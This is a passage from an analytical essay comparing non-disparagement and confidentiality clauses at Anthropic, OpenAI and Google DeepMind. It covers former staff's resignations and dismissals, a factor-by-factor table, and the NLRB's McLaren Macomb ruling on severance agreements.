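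Internal reporting can also be risky. AIWI cited figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The insider had first reported internally in 75% of the commission's successful whistleblower cases in 2021 and in 95% of the retaliation cases it documented. The figures show that reporting internally first is common and does not reliably protect the person who does it. They describe different groups and come from finance, so they can't be used to estimate the odds of retaliation at an AI company.

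### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", the Associated Press reported (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement.

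Coxon's case is weak evidence about Anthropic's severance terms, so it doesn't show that departing staff can now say what they like. According to Axios' *Scoop*, based on an interview with him, he had been at the company for only four months and left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. Because he resigned, Anthropic may never have offered him a severance agreement. Neither report mentions one. He also joined long after October 2024, so under the RSP any non-disparagement clause in his contract would have had to let him raise safety concerns, as he did. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared it would do so under pressure.

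His resignation fits Anthropic's promise to let people raise safety concerns in public, and the two employees who agreed with him are slight evidence that current employment contracts don't contain a broad gag clause. A much better test of how Anthropic treats its old agreements would be a former employee who accepted severance before June 2024 and then publicly criticised the company about something other than safety.

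## Whether Anthropic's practice differed in substance from that of other labs

Habryka thought the effect of Anthropic's agreements on public discussion was "similarly bad" to that of OpenAI's. The startup founder who had shared his severance letter wrote in the same thread that people shouldn't conflate two cases with such different stakes. They can both be right, because Habryka was talking about what the public loses when a critic keeps quiet, while the founder was talking about what critics lose if they refuse to keep quiet.

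### Anthropic and OpenAI, factor by factor

Another LessWrong commenter listed several aggravating factors that they thought had made OpenAI's conduct extraordinarily bad, because it was unclear how many applied to Anthropic. The table covers most of these factors. Except in the last row, it describes each company's practice before its 2024 policy change. "No public evidence" means that no document or first-hand account has come out.

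| Factor | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Money at stake | Severance pay; amounts not public | All vested equity, worth $1.7 million to $2 million in Kokotajlo's case |
| Already earned? | No, by McCandlish's account, which nobody in the thread contradicted | Yes |
| Who had to sign | People taking severance, by default; some staff outside the US, in their employment contracts | Departing staff in general |
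| Did it include people who resigned? | No clear public evidence | Yes |
| Secrecy | Nanda could not mention that his agreement existed; Habryka reports the same of at least one employee | Signers could not acknowledge the agreement |
| Time to sign | No public evidence | Seven days in two cases |
| Legal advice and negotiation | Nanda had a lawyer and obtained two limited exceptions; no public evidence on other signers | One person hired a lawyer and refused to sign; OpenAI threatened to exclude him from share sales |
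| Exceptions in the clause | Nanda's allowed legally protected whistleblowing and reports of crimes and regulatory breaches; no public evidence on other agreements | No exception for safety criticism reported |
| Serious concerns on leaving | No public evidence | Yes, in the case of Kokotajlo, who refused to sign |
| Response once exposed | Permission to disclose; no enforcement against safety concerns; one known full release | Promise not to cancel equity; releases, except from mutual agreements |

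Most of the gaps in the evidence concern Anthropic. Piper had leaked OpenAI documents, whereas Nanda's is the only Anthropic agreement whose wording is public. Nobody has reported that Anthropic rushed or threatened people, which counts in its favour, but some of those who would know were bound by promises of secrecy until July 2024. Nanda may also have had better conditions than most. He had a lawyer, but British law generally requires employees to take independent advice before they give up statutory employment claims, so this is little evidence of what Anthropic did elsewhere.

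OpenAI's remedy was broader than Anthropic's because its releases covered every subject, although the practice it was correcting was worse and it did not release everyone. By the summer of 2024, former OpenAI employees were probably freer than former Anthropic employees to complain publicly about their managers.

### What it cost to refuse

The founder's main argument was that people who want to criticise the company can turn down the severance, which is money they haven't already earned. A hypothetical employee earning $300,000 a year who was offered three months' pay by Anthropic would give up $75,000 by refusing. Kokotajlo expected refusal to cost him about $1.7 million, more than twenty times as much, and he had already earned that money.

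This difference matters for how fairly the company treats the employee. It also affects how much the public hears, because someone with an important criticism is much more likely to turn down $75,000 than $1.7 million. The commenter who listed the factors added that withholding earned wages from someone who won't sign could be a crime in California, although which kinds of equity count as wages is a complicated question.

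The argument is weaker for someone who has just lost her job and needs the severance to pay her rent. It also doesn't cover the employment contracts Anthropic used outside the United States, where refusing the clause presumably meant refusing the job. One commenter thought such conditions were much milder than OpenAI's, because new employees have not yet invested anything in the company, and believed that employers rarely enforce them. But new employees can't easily judge what they are giving up, because they don't know what they will later want to criticise.

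A second defence concerns dismissals. The founder pointed out that when someone dismissed for good reasons tells everyone the company treated her unfairly, it often cannot answer in public, because its reasons may involve confidential information about other employees and explaining them creates legal risk. Offering her money not to complain about the dismissal seems reasonable, and she can refuse if speaking is worth more to her.

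That would justify a narrow clause, such as the one described by the commenter who made this case for employers. The signer could say she had been paid not to complain about being fired, and she could still criticise the company years later using public information. Nanda's agreement covered any disparaging remark about Anthropic or its people and was secret. The defence therefore supports a narrower, open agreement that Anthropic could have written more than it supports Nanda's, the only one the public has seen.

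### What the public lost

Concealing the agreements misleads outsiders regardless of what the company paid for them. In the earlier example, thirty of a hundred former employees were critics, but because eighty of the hundred had signed secret agreements, an outsider would estimate only six. If only ten had signed, the estimate would be 27 if the signers were no unhappier than the rest, or 20 if all ten were critics.

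Habryka's comparison therefore holds for each signer, because silencing a critic of Anthropic misleads the public as much as silencing a critic of OpenAI. The total harm depends on how many people signed and how many of them were critics. OpenAI offered its terms to departing staff in general, and Anthropic probably offered its own to far fewer people, so the harm from Anthropic's agreements was probably smaller. Anthropic could resolve the question by publishing the number of people who signed.

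Habryka also objected that Anthropic in particular presented itself as accountable to its employees. McCandlish largely conceded this when he wrote that the routine use of these terms conflicted with the company's mission. The objection is about the standard Anthropic should meet, and doesn't make its terms more like OpenAI's. kave, who had asked who added the clauses, was unsure how much perfection to demand given the stakes, but thought Anthropic should take the initiative to avoid such mistakes. That seems fair. If a company wants outsiders to trust it partly because its staff would speak up, it should check whether its contracts allow staff to do so.

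### The "standard practice" defence

McCandlish called the terms standard, and the founder offered some evidence for this. The two severance templates he had received for his startup, one from a leading Silicon Valley investor and one from a leading law firm, both contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. So did the top three Google results for "severance agreement template". He also asked Claude, which estimated that 70–80% of startups used non-disparagement clauses and 80–90% used confidentiality clauses.

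Two templates from one founder and three search results are a tiny sample, and templates don't show what people finally signed. Claude's percentages are a language model's guesses rather than a count of contracts, and Anthropic makes the model. But the employment specialists who spoke to Fortune in 2023 gave the same impression, so both clauses were probably common.

It is less clear that the secrecy was standard. The founder's letter made the agreement's "terms and contents" confidential, while Nanda's also made its existence confidential. Employers outside AI have used the stricter wording too. In an article about a ruling by the US labour board, the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) quoted, as an example of overbroad confidentiality, a clause that let an employee reveal an agreement's "terms and existence" only to his spouse, tax adviser and lawyer.

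#### McLaren Macomb

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) protects the right of private-sector employees to act together to improve their pay and conditions. In February 2023 it decided McLaren Macomb, a case about a hospital that had offered furloughed staff severance agreements banning disparaging statements and disclosure of the terms. According to the NLRB's *Board Rules that Employers May Not Offer Severance Agreements*, an employer breaks the law simply by offering an agreement that requires employees to broadly give up their rights under the National Labor Relations Act. The board reasoned that the offer itself is an attempt to deter employees from using those rights, when they may feel they must give them up to get the severance money. Two decisions in 2020 had held that such an offer was not unlawful by itself.

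The ruling came more than a year before Anthropic, by its own account, began removing its terms. If the company's American agreements resembled the founder's template, offering them to ordinary staff in that period probably broke the board's rule. This is uncertain because none of Anthropic's American agreements are public. Even so, the ruling weakens the defence that such clauses were common, because a common clause can still be unlawful. The same problem applies to OpenAI's exit papers.

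Constangy's *No-disparagement, confidentiality provisions in separation agreements violate Section 7, NLRB says* explains that the decision covers employees without a union, but generally not supervisors. A complaint about how managers treat staff is close to the centre of what the Act protects, but a warning about a dangerous model may fall outside it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy protects safety concerns but not complaints about managers, so an American former employee may need both protections.

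The McLaren Macomb rule may not last. A federal appeals court upheld the result against the hospital, but Employment Law Worldview's *Sixth Circuit Affirms NLRB's Expansive Interpretation of Protected Concerted Activity* notes that the court used the older test and relied on the hospital's other unlawful conduct. The board applied the stricter rule again on 7 April 2026, in Prime Communications. Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now* attributes this partly to the board's lack of the three-member majority it traditionally needs to overturn a precedent.

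The board gained that majority in August, when the Senate confirmed a third Republican member. The law firm Benesch reported that the board's general counsel then asked it to overrule McLaren Macomb in a case called Valley Radiology. The new majority first reversed a different precedent, about workers who lose their temper during pickets and other protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. As of early December 2026, McLaren Macomb appears to still be in force.

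### Samin's report of a rejected objection

In late 2025 Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that its leaders could not be trusted to keep their commitments. Most of what he wrote about the non-disparagement agreements came from the 2024 thread, but he added a new claim that in at least one case an employee had tried to push back on the agreement and the company had rejected the request.

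The founder had supposed that anyone who cared could have asked for permission to mention the non-disparagement clause, as a very minor point of negotiation. On Samin's account, somebody did object, and somebody at Anthropic considered the objection and said no. If that is true, it weakens the idea that the clauses were boilerplate nobody had thought about, and it comes close to the case kave had considered much worse.

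Samin did not name his source or say when this happened, who refused, or whether the employee had wanted to remove the whole clause or only soften it. A refusal by an outside lawyer would mean less than one by a cofounder. Nanda obtained two limited exceptions, so Anthropic did sometimes negotiate. Samin's claim deserves some weight, since Habryka's original allegation also rested on an unnamed source and Nanda later confirmed its substance, but nobody has yet confirmed Samin's.

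### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

The commenter who asked in May 2024 whether Anthropic used non-disparagement agreements also asked about Google DeepMind. Sofia Liguori, a Google DeepMind research engineer in London, resigned on 20 October 2026 over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries, and spoke to the BBC although her contract barred her from criticising the company for life. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports her argument that stating facts is not criticism. That reading of such clauses is risky, because a true statement can still be disparaging.

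Her resignation led British colleagues to check their own contracts, and they found similar clauses. The Washington Post examined one contract, interviewed two employees and published the story on 3 November. According to Radar Digital's summary of the story in *Google DeepMind* (2026), dozens of staff had joined an internal discussion, and some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*. Wilkins (2026) added in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that many had signed as a condition of getting the job.

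In response, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*). A spokesperson told the Post that Google had recently removed the part of its hiring contracts that extended the ban beyond employment, and that it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". Google did not change its existing contracts, though employees want it to. One employee told the Post, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people" (quoted in The A.V. Club, *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*).

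Google's clause most resembles the terms in some of Anthropic's foreign employment contracts. Liguori joined Google DeepMind in May 2023, so Anthropic was probably not the only leading AI company using such terms at the time. The accounts of Google's contracts mention no ban on revealing the clause, which makes the contracts less misleading than Nanda's agreement. Many of the people bound by the clause seem to have forgotten it or never noticed it.

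Google's promise not to enforce the non-disparagement obligation covers criticism in general, so it is broader than Anthropic's 2024 promise about safety concerns. Both promises leave the obligation in the contract. British law protects some disclosures in the public interest, even after a person has left the company, but it doesn't protect all criticism. Anthropic also acted more than two years before Google, and put its commitment on future agreements into a published policy.

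### The restraints that remain

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had heard that the problem was how he had communicated with the evaluation group METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

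Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right because the information at issue is confidential. On either account, the dispute is about ordinary confidentiality and what staff may tell an evaluator. OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement clauses in 2024, but that did not settle this question.

The former OpenAI employee at METR thinks ordinary confidentiality and informal pressures restrain criticism more than non-disparagement clauses do, and the dispute fits that view. The informal pressures also affect people who never signed such a clause, such as an evaluator who needs a lab's cooperation or a researcher who may want to work there later.

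Liguori's experience only partly supports this. She told the BBC that people at Google feared retaliation and damage to their careers. But she told Breese that she had always been prepared to lose her job over her activism, and that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". The clause may be the main restraint on someone who has already given up her job and is ready to criticise her employer by name.
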